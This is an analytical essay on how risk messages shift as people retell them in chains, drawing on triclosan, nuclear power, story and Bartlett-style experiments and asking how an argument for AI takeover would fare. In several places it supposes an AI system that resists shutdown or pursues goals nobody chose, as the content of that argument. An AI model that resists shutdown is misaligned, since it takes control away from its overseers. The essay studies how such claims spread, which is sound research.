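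In the two-claim example, the prior is about what the speaker means, so credulity has to enter afterwards, when the listener decides whether to adopt the claim. Suppose, for illustration, that hearing an account that sounds like the takeover claim doubles listeners' odds of adopting it, which raises the probability from 50% to 67%. With unbiased speakers and 90% fidelity, the probability that a listener holds the takeover claim then settles at about 16% in a long chain. If speakers are also biased, with 95% fidelity for the takeover claim and 80% for the other, it settles at about 28%. Credulity raises the ceiling on this probability to 67%, which biased speech alone cannot do.

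### Deciding whether to repeat it

A person who understands and believes a warning may still not repeat it. This matters in a population because people who talk more have more listeners.

If people who hold the takeover claim tell twice as many others as people who hold the familiar worry do, and everything else matches the unbiased example at 90% fidelity, the takeover claim settles at about 18% of the population. If they tell half as many as people who hold the familiar worry do, perhaps because they expect to sound foolish, it settles at about 8%. The claim still could not pass 45%, even if nobody else talked about AI, because a speaker who means a takeover gets only 45% of listeners to adopt it.

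The result would be very different if people copied claims without interpreting them. The textbook chapter *Chapter 3 Biased transmission* describes a population with two cultural traits, in which people who meet someone with the favoured trait copy it one time in ten and never copy the other. Nothing counteracts this bias, so in a large population the favoured trait keeps spreading, and would go from 10% to over 90% in about 44 rounds. A slogan or a shared link might spread like this, but an argument that each person has to understand and restate probably would not.

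The evidence on whether people prefer to pass on bad news is mixed. Fessler and colleagues cite earlier research in which rumours of undesirable events spread faster and more widely than rumours of desirable ones, even when the two were equally important and believable.

*Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* reports a contrary result from a network experiment in which participants could send their neighbours "danger" or "safe" signals before a possible disaster. Safe signals were more likely to set off a chain of further signals, whether or not a disaster was coming. When a disaster was coming, false reassurance spread further than true warnings in the first round, though warnings spread further in later rounds. A signal is much simpler than an argument, and the danger signal went together with evacuating, which may have put people off sending it. The experiment is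 still a reason not to assume that alarm always spreads more readily than reassurance, particularly among people with no experience of the danger.

### A simulation in which worry feeds on itself

The model that Moussaïd and colleagues built alongside their triclosan chains deals only with alarm. Each message has $n^-$ negative and $n^+$ positive statements, and its signal $\sigma$ is the negative share, $n^- / (n^- + n^+)$.

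Each person $i$ starts with an initial risk perception $\alpha_i^0$ between 0 (no danger) and 1 (extreme danger). On hearing the message, the person moves part of the way towards its signal:

$$\alpha_i = \alpha_i^0 + s\,(\sigma - \alpha_i^0)$$

The influence factor $s$ sets how far the listener moves toward the message's signal. At 0 the listener ignores the message, and at 1 the listener adopts its signal entirely. Moussaïd and colleagues estimated $s$ at 0.45 from their participants, within the range of 0.3 to 0.5 found in earlier research. For example, someone who starts at 0.65 and hears a balanced message ($\sigma$ = 0.5) moves to about 0.58.

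The person then passes on a slightly altered message. The number of negative statements goes up by one with a probability equal to the speaker's worry, $\alpha_i$, and otherwise goes down by one. The number of positive statements does the opposite, rising with probability $1 - \alpha_i$ and otherwise falling. (The preprint's formula has these two probabilities the other way round, which would make worried speakers add reassurance. That contradicts both the experiment and the simulation results in the same paper, so it is probably a misprint.)

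The rule makes 0.5 a tipping point. A speaker whose worry is above 0.5 will, on average, make the message more alarming, and one below 0.5 will make it less so. From the two formulas, the average message therefore becomes more alarming whenever

$$(1 - s)\,\alpha^0 + s\,\sigma > 0.5$$

Suppose everyone in a group starts out mildly worried, at 0.65, with an influence factor of 0.45, and the first person hears ten negative and ten positive statements. The left-hand side is 0.58, so the message becomes more negative with retelling. Each version leaves the next listener a little more worried than the last, and that listener makes the message more negative still. Ignoring chance variation, the negative share reaches about 60% after ten retellings and 100% after about thirty. By then, hearing the message raises each new listener's worry from 0.65 to about 0.81.

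The signal moves towards the group's prior and then past it, which cannot happen under the convergence theory. The difference comes entirely from how people speak. In the simulation, each speaker keeps the message and pushes it further in the direction he or she already leans, and the next speaker pushes it again from there. If each speaker instead composed a fresh message whose negative share matched his or her own worry, the signal would go from 50% to 58%, 62% and 64%, and stop at 65%, the group's prior.

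The same mechanism works in the other direction. A group that starts at 0.3 turns the balanced message into pure reassurance, and its listeners end up at about 0.17. The model has no built-in bias toward bad news. Moussaïd and colleagues found that a neutral message quickly became more alarming in a group whose members all started at 1, and settled at that initial view, which was already the maximum.

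The outcome is least predictable when both the group and the message start neutral. The first few changes are random, and later speakers reinforce them in whichever direction they go. Some chains end in high alarm and others in complacency. The average over many chains is still 0.5, though few chains end there.

A sufficiently one-sided message can also persuade a group that leans the other way. With an influence factor of 0.45, a group with a starting worry of 0.3 tends to make a message more alarming if the message is more than about 74% negative. Below a starting worry of about 0.09, no message is negative enough to have this effect. So in this model, retelling could make an audience with moderate doubts about AI risk more worried, while a firmly dismissive audience would return to calm.

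### How far to trust the simulation

When Moussaïd and colleagues gave the simulated people the same spread of initial views as their participants, the model's results at the tenth position did not differ significantly from the participants'. But only ten of the fifteen chains had a tenth person, and a test with so few people can easily miss a real difference.

In the model, a speaker's worry is also the only thing that determines which way a message changes. In the experiment, more worried participants shifted their messages towards danger, but the correlation was only 0.25, so worry accounted for about 6% of the variation between speakers.

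The simulation also simplifies the influence equation by keeping its slope and dropping its constant. The line that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their participants had a slope of 0.45 and a constant of −0.14, so someone who heard a message that exactly matched their initial view ended up, on average, 0.14 less worried. If the simulation included the constant, a group starting at 0.65 would make a message more alarming only if the message was already about 63% negative, instead of 32%, and the balanced message in the example above would drift towards reassurance.

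The constant may come from the questionnaires. If participants were less worried about triclosan than about the chemicals they rated beforehand, their prior was lower than 0.65, and a preference for bad news, rather than what they already believed, would have to explain more of the growing share of negative statements.

The simulated message also keeps about the same number of statements, whereas real messages get shorter. Adding one negative statement and dropping one positive one makes a balanced message of twenty statements 55% negative, but a balanced message of four becomes 75% negative. A short message about AI could therefore become one-sided much faster than the simulation suggests.

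### Where the theories agree and where they part

The predictions for alarm depend on the audience and the first message. The simulation column of the table uses an influence factor of 0.45. In the other two columns, an audience's prior for the negative share of a message is assumed to equal its initial worry.

| Audience's initial worry | First message | Convergence to the prior | Convergence plus a bias toward bad news | Moussaïd simulation |
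|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Balanced | Rises to 65% negative | Rises past 65% | Rises towards 100% |
| 0.5 | Balanced | Stays near 50% | Rises | Goes to either extreme by chance |
| 0.3 | Balanced | Falls to 30% | Ends above 30% | Falls towards 0% |
| 0.3 | 90% negative | Falls to 30% | Ends above 30% | Tends to rise |

We can't use the direction of change in the first row to distinguish between the theories, just as we couldn't with the triclosan chains. The last row most closely resembles the case of a takeover argument reaching an unworried public.

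Comparing where chains with different first messages end can't distinguish convergence to the prior from convergence to a point above it. The first message eventually stops mattering even when speakers are biased, so in the two-claim example both a takeover and a familiar worry lead to 17%. If the chains end close together, that rules out the simulation's dependence on the starting point. To find out whether they converged to the prior, researchers would also need to measure it separately, by asking people who have heard nothing what they think a worried friend is likely to mean.

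Even then, the difference could be hard to detect. If the true figures were 10% and 17%, an experiment would need roughly 150 long chains to have an 80% chance of telling them apart at the usual significance level. Both theories predict that, for an audience like this one, most people at the end of a chain will be talking about a familiar worry. The difference between the theories would matter more if listeners trusted what they heard almost completely, because the same biased speakers would then raise the takeover claim to 59%.

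Researchers can measure the ceiling on how far retelling spreads a claim with just one listener per account. They could give people a short, alarming account of AI and ask which claim they think the speaker had in mind. If only a third say a takeover, vivid retelling alone should not carry that claim to more than about a third of that audience.

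## Experiments in which retold risk messages grew more alarming

At least three chain experiments have found that messages become more negative as people retell them. One used messages about an antibacterial chemical, another used messages about nuclear power and food additives, and the third used a short story. None of them dealt with AI, so applying their results to arguments about AI takeover is an inference.

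### Conversations about triclosan

Moussaïd and colleagues ran their 15 triclosan chains in April 2013. The first participant in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles with differing views of the chemical, which the researchers had taken from the first page of Google results. That participant then discussed triclosan with a second for as long as they liked. The first person left, and the second, who had only just heard about the subject, had to explain it to a third. The chains had between 7 and 12 members, and the researchers analysed up to the first ten members of each.

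Most of the information disappeared quickly. In one chain that Moussaïd and colleagues describe in detail, the first speaker mentioned 30 of the 61 units of information. Thirteen of these reached the next conversation, and only three reached the end, all of them distorted. People along the chain added seven new units, and two of those lasted to the end.

People dropped the most information in the first two retellings. After that, each unit of information had about a 20% chance of being lost at every retelling, whether it concerned a side effect, a personal anecdote or the places where triclosan is found. At that rate, a four-step argument like the one for AI takeover would reach the next listener intact about 41% of the time, and the listener after that about 17% of the time. This assumes that people forget each step independently. Steps that explain one another might last longer together,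 or people might see no point in repeating the others once one is lost.

Both warnings and reassurance became rarer as messages were retold, but reassurance faded faster. According to the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted, the tenth speaker in a chain made about 24% as many negative statements as the first, but only about 11% as many positive ones. If the first speaker's statements were half negative and half positive, about 69% of the tenth speaker's would be negative.

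That figure is close to the participants' average initial worry of 0.65, so it is consistent with both a preference for bad news and a shift towards what the members already expected.

The evidence from individual speakers is inconclusive. Most passed on proportionally more of the warnings than of the reassurance, but some did the opposite and others treated both alike. More worried speakers tended to make their messages more negative, but they rated how worried they were after the conversations, so talking about the dangers may have caused their worry.

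The messages also seem to have influenced the people who heard them. Participants' ratings moved by 0.19 on average, and the change correlated at 0.55 with the gap between the message and the participant's initial rating. Some of that correlation is probably an artefact, because both quantities subtract the same initial rating and would be somewhat related even if the message had no effect. For example, someone who happened to give an unusually high first rating would probably give a lower second one, and would probably also have heard a message less negative than their first rating.

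The content of the chains diverged as the message was retold. Moussaïd and colleagues compared pairs of chains at the same position and calculated the share of units in one that were missing from the other. That share averaged 0.53 for the first speakers and 0.87 for the tenth. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding and a third on environmental damage.

Forgetting alone could explain most of the rise from 0.53 to 0.87. If a speaker mentions 30 of the 61 units at random, there is a 51% chance that any particular unit from another chain is missing. If the speaker mentions only five, as at the end of the chain described above, the chance is 92%. Random forgetting would therefore produce a similar rise if the other chains shrank in about the same way. There is little sign that the chains were converging on a shared worry, which isn't surprising for a chemical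 that none of the participants knew. People do have expectations about AI, so chains about a takeover might grow more alike instead.

### Nuclear power and food additives

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, studied whether alarm grows more for dread risks than for other dangers. People see dread risks as uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and catastrophic. Plane crashes and nuclear accidents are typical examples, and an AI takeover would also fit. Job losses and scams fit less well, since they are rarely fatal.

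In one experiment, 14 chains of eight people passed along messages, seven chains about nuclear power (high dread) and seven about food additives (low dread). The first person in each chain read four articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements, then wrote a message for the next person, who read only that message before writing another. Coders counted the negative and positive statements in each message, so "Remember Chernobyl?" would count as one negative statement, the same as a detailed warning about radioactive waste.

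Across all positions in the chains, 74% of the statements about nuclear power and 65% of those about food additives were negative, compared with 50% in the articles. Messages in the second half of the chains were also significantly more negative than those in the first half.

Jagiello and Hills concluded that negativity rises faster for dreaded topics, but their experiment doesn't establish this. When they analysed the topics separately, the negative share changed significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food additive chains. The same underlying trend can produce a significant result for one topic and not the other, especially with only seven chains each. When the topics were compared directly, the effect of position in the chain did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.62). The experiment does show that people wrote more negatively about nuclear power overall.

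Participants' own ratings of the danger rose by about 13 points out of 100, with no difference between the topics.

These chains are better evidence for a bias towards bad news than the triclosan chains are. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' average concern was 0.48 for nuclear power and 0.36 for food additives. If those ratings matched what people expected to hear, a balanced message about food additives should have become more reassuring, but most of the statements people passed on were negative. However, the ratings didn't measure expectations. Jagiello and Hills asked people how concerned they would be about a new nuclear plant near their home, or about a rise in food additives in their country. Someone unconcerned about either could still expect most conversations about them to be about accidents and cancer.

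The topics also differ in many ways besides dread, and participants had probably heard other people's retellings before the experiment. Jagiello and Hills suggest using invented risks in future experiments to limit the effect of what people have already heard. Arguments about AI takeover have the same problem, at least among people who have seen films about it.

Halfway through the chains, Jagiello and Hills gave some participants the original articles as well as the latest message. This made their accounts more accurate but did not significantly reduce the share of negative statements.

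### What listeners already knew

Before reading anything, participants rated their own knowledge of the topic from 0 to 100. Jagiello and Hills used a regression to estimate how these ratings related to the messages people wrote, controlling for how negative the message they received was and how dangerous they initially thought the topic was.

People who knew more wrote less negative messages. Across both topics, a 50-point difference in knowledge went with a message about 18 points less negative. The difference was 24 points for food additives and 11 points for nuclear power, though the nuclear power result was not statistically significant (p = 0.099). The gap between these two estimates is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be chance and does not establish that knowledge protects people less when the topic is frightening.

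Knowledge also made people's own opinions steadier. The correlation between the negativity of the message and the change in how dangerous participants thought the topic was fell from 0.54 in the least knowledgeable third to 0.34 in the most knowledgeable third. So an informed listener may keep roughly the same opinion after hearing an alarming message and still pass on a fairly alarming one.

The sample included few real experts. The third of participants who rated their knowledge highest gave scores between 39 and 71, on a scale where 20 to 40 meant having followed the news coverage and anything above 60 meant studying a related science. The researchers did not test these ratings or assign participants to know more or less, so people who chose to read about nuclear power may have liked it already.

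Knowledge about AI could make a retold message more or less alarming. Someone who has read a lot about takeover arguments can repeat the doubts about step four, which would make the message calmer. They can also explain why a system might have goals that nobody chose, which gives listeners a reason to take the danger seriously. In that case, knowledge would keep more of the argument intact without making it more reassuring. The nuclear and food additive chains can't separate these effects, because the coders recorded whether statements were negative, but not whether the argument still held together.

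### Good, bad and ambiguous events

When Bebbington and colleagues had people retell short stories in chains, negative events outlasted positive ones and ambiguous events took on a more negative meaning. Where more negative events survived, ambiguous events also tended to become negative, which the researchers take as a sign of one general bias.

The effect on ambiguous events matters more for AI arguments. If people give phrases such as "lose control" their more negative meaning, retelling could turn a cautious claim into a confident one without anyone adding a new danger.

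Bebbington and colleagues also expected anxious people to pass on more bad news, but showing participants videos that raised or lowered their anxiety made no difference. If that holds for AI, frightening news coverage would not by itself make people's retellings more negative, though it could change what they expect to hear. In an online journal club on their paper, Thomas Müller noted that the experiment had no group with a neutral video, so it couldn't show whether both videos had shifted people in the same direction.

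Another member of the journal club, Piers Kelly, wondered what would have happened if participants had believed the story was true. A good story needs a problem, so people have more reason to keep the bad events and drop the pleasant ones when they think they are retelling fiction than when they think the account is true. This objection is weaker for the triclosan and nuclear chains, which began with real news articles. The objection may apply more to AI takeover than to most risks, because a listener who hears the argument as science fiction might retell it as a story, with the most dramatic parts first.

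Müller also noted that some ambiguous events became positive. More of them became clearly good or bad than stayed ambiguous. Retelling may therefore remove uncertainty as well as make messages more negative. A listener could turn "experts disagree about whether this will happen" into "experts say it won't".

An experiment with 425 people varied the social context in which they passed on a story. Negative information survived better than positive information overall, but the advantage was smaller when participants were more socially connected. Talk between close colleagues might therefore be less biased towards bad news than messages between strangers.

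### Retelling a message and choosing to share it

To compare retelling with choosing to share, Acerbi wrote three short stories, each in two versions that differed in one detail. The detail was neutral in one version and negative, threatening or disgusting in the other, depending on the story. He had 1,080 people retell the stories in three-person chains and asked another 1,200 whether they would share them on social media.

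Negative content had an advantage both in the chains and in decisions about sharing posts. Threatening content had an advantage only in the chains, and disgusting content had none in either setting. The odds that someone would share the negative version were about 1.9 times those for the neutral version if the post was anonymous, and about 1.8 times if friends would see it. The threatening version did slightly better than its neutral version in both cases, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

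In Acerbi's main analysis, which measured how much of the whole story people retained, the threatening version did better. But when he looked only at the detail that differed between the two versions, the threatening detail survived no better than the neutral one. A threat may help people remember the story around it without being especially memorable itself. If so, the danger in a takeover argument would hold listeners' attention and they would remember the rest, such as the failed tests, but forget exactly what the danger was.

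People agreed to share a story 27% of the time when posting anonymously and 18% of the time with friends. Acerbi suggests that the stories weren't personally relevant, and that people may worry more about their reputation among friends. Both problems would also discourage people from sharing an argument about AI takeover, which can seem remote and might make the speaker sound odd.

He compared negative stories with neutral ones but not positive ones, so the results might reflect a preference for emotion in general. According to people's ratings, the negative story also differed more from its neutral version than the other two did, which may be why it did best. Participants also only said what they would share.

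Other research on sharing found less of an advantage for bad news. *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions reveal little preference for transmitting negative or high-arousal content* (van Leeuwen, Parren and colleagues, 2018) reports six online studies of Americans. In the first two, participants more often chose to pass on short texts that were positive and calm. If people simply repeated whatever alarmed them, a chain would show the opposite.

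The two kinds of result are compatible if people remember bad news well but don't always want to deliver it. In a review, Stubbersfield (2022) comes to a similar view about content in general, that some preferences work mainly through attention and memory and others mainly through the choice to share.

### Looking competent by warning people

One reason to pass on a warning is that it can make the speaker look well informed. Boyer and Parren (2015), in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, showed Americans pairs of nearly identical texts by two different people and asked which writer seemed more competent. In one pair, about a guided trek in the Amazon, one writer mentioned leeches that can cause serious burns and the other mentioned colourful birds and flowers. Of the 111 people whose answers they kept, 73% chose the writer who mentioned the leeches and 22% chose the other.

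The result was similar for a computer program that might damage a hard disk, with 69% choosing the writer who gave the warning. It was weaker for a recipe, at 56% against 40%, where the warning was only that the stew might turn bitter.

In a second study, Boyer and Parren replaced the neutral sentence with one that was negative but not dangerous, such as a remark that the Amazon region is poor. About as many people as before preferred the writer who gave the warning, so it was the warning that made a writer look competent, rather than bad news in general. In another study, they used two pairs of texts in which the warning and the negative sentence sounded about equally dangerous, and the preference disappeared.

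Including a warning raised usefulness ratings only when readers had already seen a similar text without one. When participants read and rated one text at a time, the first text they saw scored about the same with a warning (5.4 out of 7) as without one (5.5). In the last study, participants judged the writer who gave the warning as more competent but less pleasant.

This could help the takeover claim when everyone else is talking about jobs and scams, because a person who mentions a danger the others missed may seem to know more. It could equally help someone who brings up scams among people who think AI is harmless. Neither claim would benefit simply from being more extreme.

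Boyer and Parren chose ordinary products because they thought participants would reject outlandish claims. They suspect that the effect would be at least as strong for more serious threats, if people believed them. Many listeners won't believe a claim about AI takeover at first, and a warning that sounds absurd might make the speaker look foolish. Boyer and Parren also speculate that someone who gives a false warning may keep the reputation it earned, because people rarely test warnings. A warning about AI takeover would be unusually hard for a listener to check.

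### Keeping the emotion while changing the facts

Other research suggests that retellers try to reproduce the feeling a story gave them. In *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game*, Breithaupt and colleagues ran a study with 2,389 participants, using stories that were almost identical except for how surprising the ending was. Retellers preserved the degree of surprise quite accurately at every level, even when they dropped or changed the event that had caused it.

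If fear worked the same way, an AI takeover argument would stay about as frightening as it was for the first listener, but the reason for the fear would change and the takeover claim would be lost. Someone who remembers feeling alarmed but not why may attach the feeling to a danger that is easier to explain, such as mass unemployment.

Risk, however, may be an exception. *Quantifying the retention of emotions across story retellings* (He, Breithaupt and colleagues, 2023) analysed 25,728 retellings of stories about joy, sadness, embarrassment, disgust and risk. In one risk story, a man called Taylor puts all his savings into a start-up and borrows more from the bank to invest. Three people retold each story in turn, and the average length fell from 183 words to 87, then 66, then 50.

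He and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa to recognise the type and strength of emotion in each story. They used its internal representations to measure how similar each retelling was to the original. The retellings preserved risk and disgust least well. An earlier analysis of stories from the same collection, based on readers' appraisals, also found that they were poorly preserved.

For risk, similarity to the original fell by only about 0.04 between the first and third retellings, and for every emotion the average retelling stayed above 0.8, where 1 means identical. The similarity score also can't show the direction of a change, because a retelling that makes Taylor's investment sound more reckless and one that makes it sound sensible both lower the score.

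This makes the finding hard to compare with the triclosan chains. The finding is that a story's riskiness is less stable than its happiness. A bias towards bad news would predict this, but it would also happen if retellers forgot the detail that made the story risky. In Taylor's story, leaving out the loan makes the ending less alarming. An AI takeover argument may become less alarming in the same way if a listener forgets that the system can resist shutdown, which is much of what makes the argument frightening.

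### Messages more alarming than their audience expects

None of these experiments was designed to start with a message more alarming than its audience expected. The nuclear and food additive chains began with balanced articles, the triclosan chains with conflicting articles, and the story chains with a mix of good and bad events. Some of the stories that He and colleagues used described high risks, but nobody measured what the audience expected.

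The regression by Jagiello and Hills estimates how negative a person's message will be from the negativity of the one they received. Each extra 10 points of negativity in the incoming message adds about 5.7 points to the outgoing one. This suggests that a difference between two messages shrinks by almost half at each retelling, and that a chain of similar people settles at a level that depends on their initial worry and knowledge.

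The table applies their combined estimates for both topics to an original message that is 90% negative. I chose the values for initial worry and knowledge, both on a scale from 0 to 100, for illustration.

| Listeners' initial worry | Listeners' knowledge | After 1 retelling | After 3 | Long chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 84% negative | 78% | 76% |
| 30 | 60 | 73% | 58% | 51% |
| 80 | 30 | 93% | 96% | 97% |

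For the audience in the first row, which is neither worried nor well informed, the message becomes less alarming but stays mostly negative. A balanced message would rise to the same 76%. The theory of priors predicts this pattern when people also have a bias towards bad news. By contrast, in the Moussaïd simulation, a 90% negative message given to such an audience tends to become even more alarming.

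The calculation goes beyond the data because it treats a correlation between participants as cause and effect and assumes that a takeover argument would behave like messages about nuclear power or food additives. The 76% may also reflect only the listeners' prior expectations. People who rate a danger at 30 may still expect three-quarters of what anyone says about it to be negative, and Jagiello and Hills did not ask participants what they expected.

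Listeners' own worry should rise too, though not to the level of the message. The line that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their participants' data predicts that someone whose worry starts at 30 will rise to about 43 after hearing a message that is 90% negative. The equivalent estimate from Jagiello and Hills, for someone with a knowledge rating of 30, is about 60.

Both estimates concern alarm only, so they don't show whether the message would still be about a takeover.

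## Experiments in which unfamiliar content was replaced by familiar content

The triclosan and nuclear power chains measured how negative a message became. Older experiments examined the subject matter of messages, especially whether people replace unfamiliar things with familiar ones. None of these older experiments dealt with AI, and few used arguments.

### The War of the Ghosts

Bartlett passed a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", along chains of British participants. Xu and Griffiths (2010) report in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction* that many supernatural details disappeared or were replaced with things familiar in English culture. Bartlett also showed one person an Egyptian hieroglyph that looks like an owl, and after several people had redrawn it in turn from memory, it had become a cat.

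The best-known replacements come from a companion experiment, in which each person recalled the story several times over periods ranging from minutes to years. According to Study Mind's *Bartlett (Memory)*, a set of revision notes for students, "canoe" became "boat" and "seal hunting" became "fishing". Both changes keep the general meaning but remove the unfamiliar detail. Someone who hears that an AI system resisted being switched off, and repeats that it malfunctioned, makes the same kind of change, keeping the idea that a machine went wrong but leaving out its motive.

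Bartlett wrote that arguments, too, tended to shrink to "a bald expression of conventional opinion" as people passed them on. If that holds for arguments about AI, the four-step takeover argument could lose its conclusion in retelling, because that conclusion is not yet a conventional opinion.

Bartlett ran these experiments loosely by modern standards. In *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), a reprinted chapter of his 1932 book, he says he wanted to study the combined effect of changes made by many people. He did not measure what his participants expected beforehand, so he could only judge afterwards that a story had moved towards their expectations. The owl may have become a cat because people expect cats, or because one person early in the chain drew a poor owl. Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, notes that psychologists of the time had not settled what counted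 as an experiment, and that many did qualitative studies of individuals.

Some of Bartlett's own results also fit his theory badly. He expected people to pass on familiar material accurately, but when he gave a newspaper report of a cricket match to participants who mostly followed the sport, they made almost every possible mistake. In *Misremembering Bartlett*, Ost and Costall argue that later psychologists have wrongly credited him with the view that memory is always distorted. Bartlett also claimed that one person's errors increase over time. In *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, Bergman and Roediger report that earlier attempts to repeat that result had failed, and they followed his procedure more closely in their own study.

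A later chain experiment compared the ghost story with a familiar one. Eighty undergraduates, in 16 chains of five, passed on both "The War of the Ghosts" and "The Vanishing Hitchhiker", an urban legend dating to at least the 1870s. On average, their versions contained 24% of the details of the hitchhiker story and 21% of the details of the ghost story. The researchers found no reliable difference in how many of the broader themes survived.

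The researchers told half of the chains to write as if for a police officer and the other half as if for a friend. The familiar story survived better than the unfamiliar one when people wrote for a police officer, but about equally well when they wrote for a friend. Most conversations about AI are more like talking to a friend. Familiarity may therefore have less effect on how much of a message people keep than on what they put in the gaps. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers counted what survived but did not score what replaced it.

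*Bartlett revisited* (2014) compares word lists passed from person to person with lists that one person recalled several times. By the final recall, the lists passed between people were less accurate and contained more distortion relative to the amount people recalled correctly. A researcher who explains the takeover argument to twenty audiences would therefore probably stay closer to the original than a chain of twenty people would.

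### Chains with known expectations

Later experiments supplied what Bartlett's lacked: material for which researchers already knew what people expect, and chains that started in different places.

In 2007, psychologists published a test of this kind with 288 undergraduates in Louisiana. Each student saw a horizontal bar on a screen, guessed how tall a matching vertical bar should be and then saw the correct height. After 50 of these trials, the student gave 50 more answers without correction. Those answers became the "correct" heights for the next student. Nobody told the students that others would learn from their answers.

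Earlier research had shown that people most readily learn a straight-line rule in which longer bars go with taller ones. Eight chains of nine students started with that rule. Eight started with the opposite rule (longer bars go with shorter ones), eight with a U-shaped curve and eight with random heights. In 28 of the 32 chains, the students settled on the first rule, usually within a few people. Three chains ended with the opposite rule, and one had not settled by the ninth student.

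All eight chains that started with the opposite rule passed it on at least once, but only two ended with it. It also appeared in three chains that started with the curve or with random heights. The theory of priors predicts a minority like this. Three chains out of 32 is 9%, though with so few chains the true share could be from about 2% to 25%. If the takeover claim behaved like the opposite rule, it would often survive a retelling or two and then be replaced, and it would occasionally appear in a chain that began with another worry.

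Xu and Griffiths taught people what to expect. Students at Berkeley learned to recognise fish from an imaginary farm, where the fish averaged 3.66 cm wide for one group and 4.72 cm for the other. Each student then saw a fish for half a second and adjusted a second fish on the screen until it seemed to match. The first student in each group did this for 120 fish of widely varying widths, the next student copied the first student's versions, and so on through 18 students.

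The first students in the two groups produced nearly identical average widths for the same fish, 4.22 cm and 4.21 cm. The eighteenth students produced averages of 3.20 cm and 3.68 cm, and the wider average came from the group that had trained on wider fish.

One student at each position produced all 120 fish, which weakens this evidence, because some of the final difference could come from the habits of the last few students in each group. The final gap was also less than half the gap in training, and both groups ended below their trained averages. Xu and Griffiths suspected that people already expected fish to be narrower, and a further experiment without training showed a general bias of that kind.

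An hour or so in the laboratory changed what people expected but did not replace what they already assumed. Similarly, someone who has heard one good explanation of the takeover argument may still fall back on an older idea, such as a film about an evil machine, when they try to remember it.

In another experiment, Xu and Griffiths had each participant form three chains alone. The chains began with a narrow, a medium and a wide fish, and participants later copied each of their own answers as a new fish. Xu and Griffiths mixed in other fish so that participants would not notice. For most people, the three chains met after about 20 rounds. The two training groups again settled at different average widths, 3.32 cm and 4.01 cm, this time with about 20 people in each group instead of one person at each position.

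However, Xu and Griffiths excluded six of 46 participants, some because their three chains did not meet and others because they failed other checks. The experiment is good evidence about where chains settle when they converge, but it can't show how often they fail to converge.

Convergence was much faster with categories. In *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006) showed people pictures of amoebae whose nuclei were round or square, black or white, and large or small. Each "species" contained four of the eight possible kinds of amoeba. Participants saw two members of a species and chose the complete species from 15 possibilities. In a later round, the computer showed them two members of the species they had chosen.

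Each person worked through six chains, each starting with a different type of species. In the simplest type, all the members share one feature, such as a round nucleus. Answers changed very little after the second or third round, whatever the starting type. Griffiths and colleagues used people's choices to estimate a 69% prior for the simplest type, although it includes only six of the 70 possible species.

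They estimated this from the same experiment they used to test the theory, so the close match is less impressive than it would be with an independent measure. They also left out 48 of the 117 participants, because a statistical model classed their answers as probably random. To slow the chains down, they ran a second experiment with three examples instead of two, which left only five possible species. The estimated prior for the simplest type was similar, at 65%.

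| Material | Starting points | Where most chains ended | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar lengths and heights | Four rules | Longer goes with taller | Within a few people |
| Fish widths, one person | Three widths | Near the trained average, but narrower | About 20 rounds |
| Amoeba species, one person | Six types | One shared feature | Two or three rounds |

The speeds may have differed partly because the tasks left people with different amounts of uncertainty. A person who has just seen a fish knows its width fairly precisely, while a person who has seen two amoebae still has 15 possible species to choose from. A hurried remark about the dangers of AI is more like the two amoebae, since it could fit many different worries.

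These experiments are the clearest tests of convergence, but their material is the least like an argument. People have no reason to fear the width of a fish, or to worry that remembering it correctly will make them look foolish. The experiments show that people's expectations can replace the original content as it passes along a chain when fear, reputation and the wish to tell a good story don't also influence what they pass on.

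### Science and stereotypes

Verbal messages are harder to score, but some experiments have used material closer to an AI risk argument. In 2000, the psychologist Adrian Bangerter published a study in which people passed along a scientific account of human conception. The retold versions moved towards gender stereotypes, with an active sperm and a passive egg. Retelling could similarly change step two of the takeover argument, which explains why a system would avoid shutdown, because many listeners would find it easier to describe a machine that is afraid to die.

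*How can you capture cultural dynamics?*, a review of research methods, describes an experiment in which the psychologist Yoshihisa Kashima wrote a story and had it passed along chains of people. Some of its details fitted gender stereotypes and others contradicted them. The first and second people in the chains reproduced the details that contradicted the stereotypes, but further along, the details that fitted them survived better.

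This result suggests that short chains can be misleading. Acerbi used chains of three people and notes that this is the standard length, which researchers consider long enough to show which content has an advantage. If Kashima had stopped after two or three people, he might have concluded that surprising information has the advantage. A takeover claim could change in the same way. The first listener might repeat it because it is startling, and the next few people, who hear a shorter and less convincing version, might turn it into something they find easier to believe.

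Stereotypes may even return after researchers have removed them. In an experiment in *Many Mickles Make a Muckle*, participants learned the personalities of eight women and eight men. Each person had two stereotypically feminine traits, such as "caring", two stereotypically masculine traits, such as "arrogant", and two neutral traits. The women and the men started with identical traits, so the first participant had no stereotype to learn. The researchers then passed each participant's memories to the next and conclude that gender stereotypes re-emerged spontaneously.

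An AI version of this experiment would also give a takeover, job losses and scams equal weight at the start, so that any later difference would have to come from the participants.

The published experiment that comes closest to an AI takeover argument used four texts about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva (Courvoisier, Clémence and Green, 2013). Two described a controversy over whether it might create black holes, and the other two gave a history of its construction. The texts also mentioned the collider's benefits for either nuclear science or computing. Of the 181 participants, one group each summarised one of the texts, and a second group each summarised one of those summaries.

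Black holes from a particle accelerator resemble an AI takeover in that both are catastrophes a new technology might cause through a mechanism few people can explain. The comparison between nuclear science and computing is also useful, because many readers already associate "nuclear" with danger, while "computing" has fewer such associations. An experiment on AI risk could describe the same takeover scenario in a text about military drones and in one about office software, then check whether the surrounding subject changes what people think the danger is. Two retellings would probably not be enough, because the stereotypes became dominant only late in Kashima's chains.

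*Transforming scientific information with everyday thinking*, a thesis from the University of Lausanne, supports the general idea with correlational, experimental and field studies. In five of its studies, people made sense of scientific information by connecting it to attitudes and beliefs they already held, a process called anchoring. Anchoring does not always remove the new information. For example, someone could understand AI takeover by comparing it to a powerful company that ignores its regulators, and still keep the idea that people might lose control.

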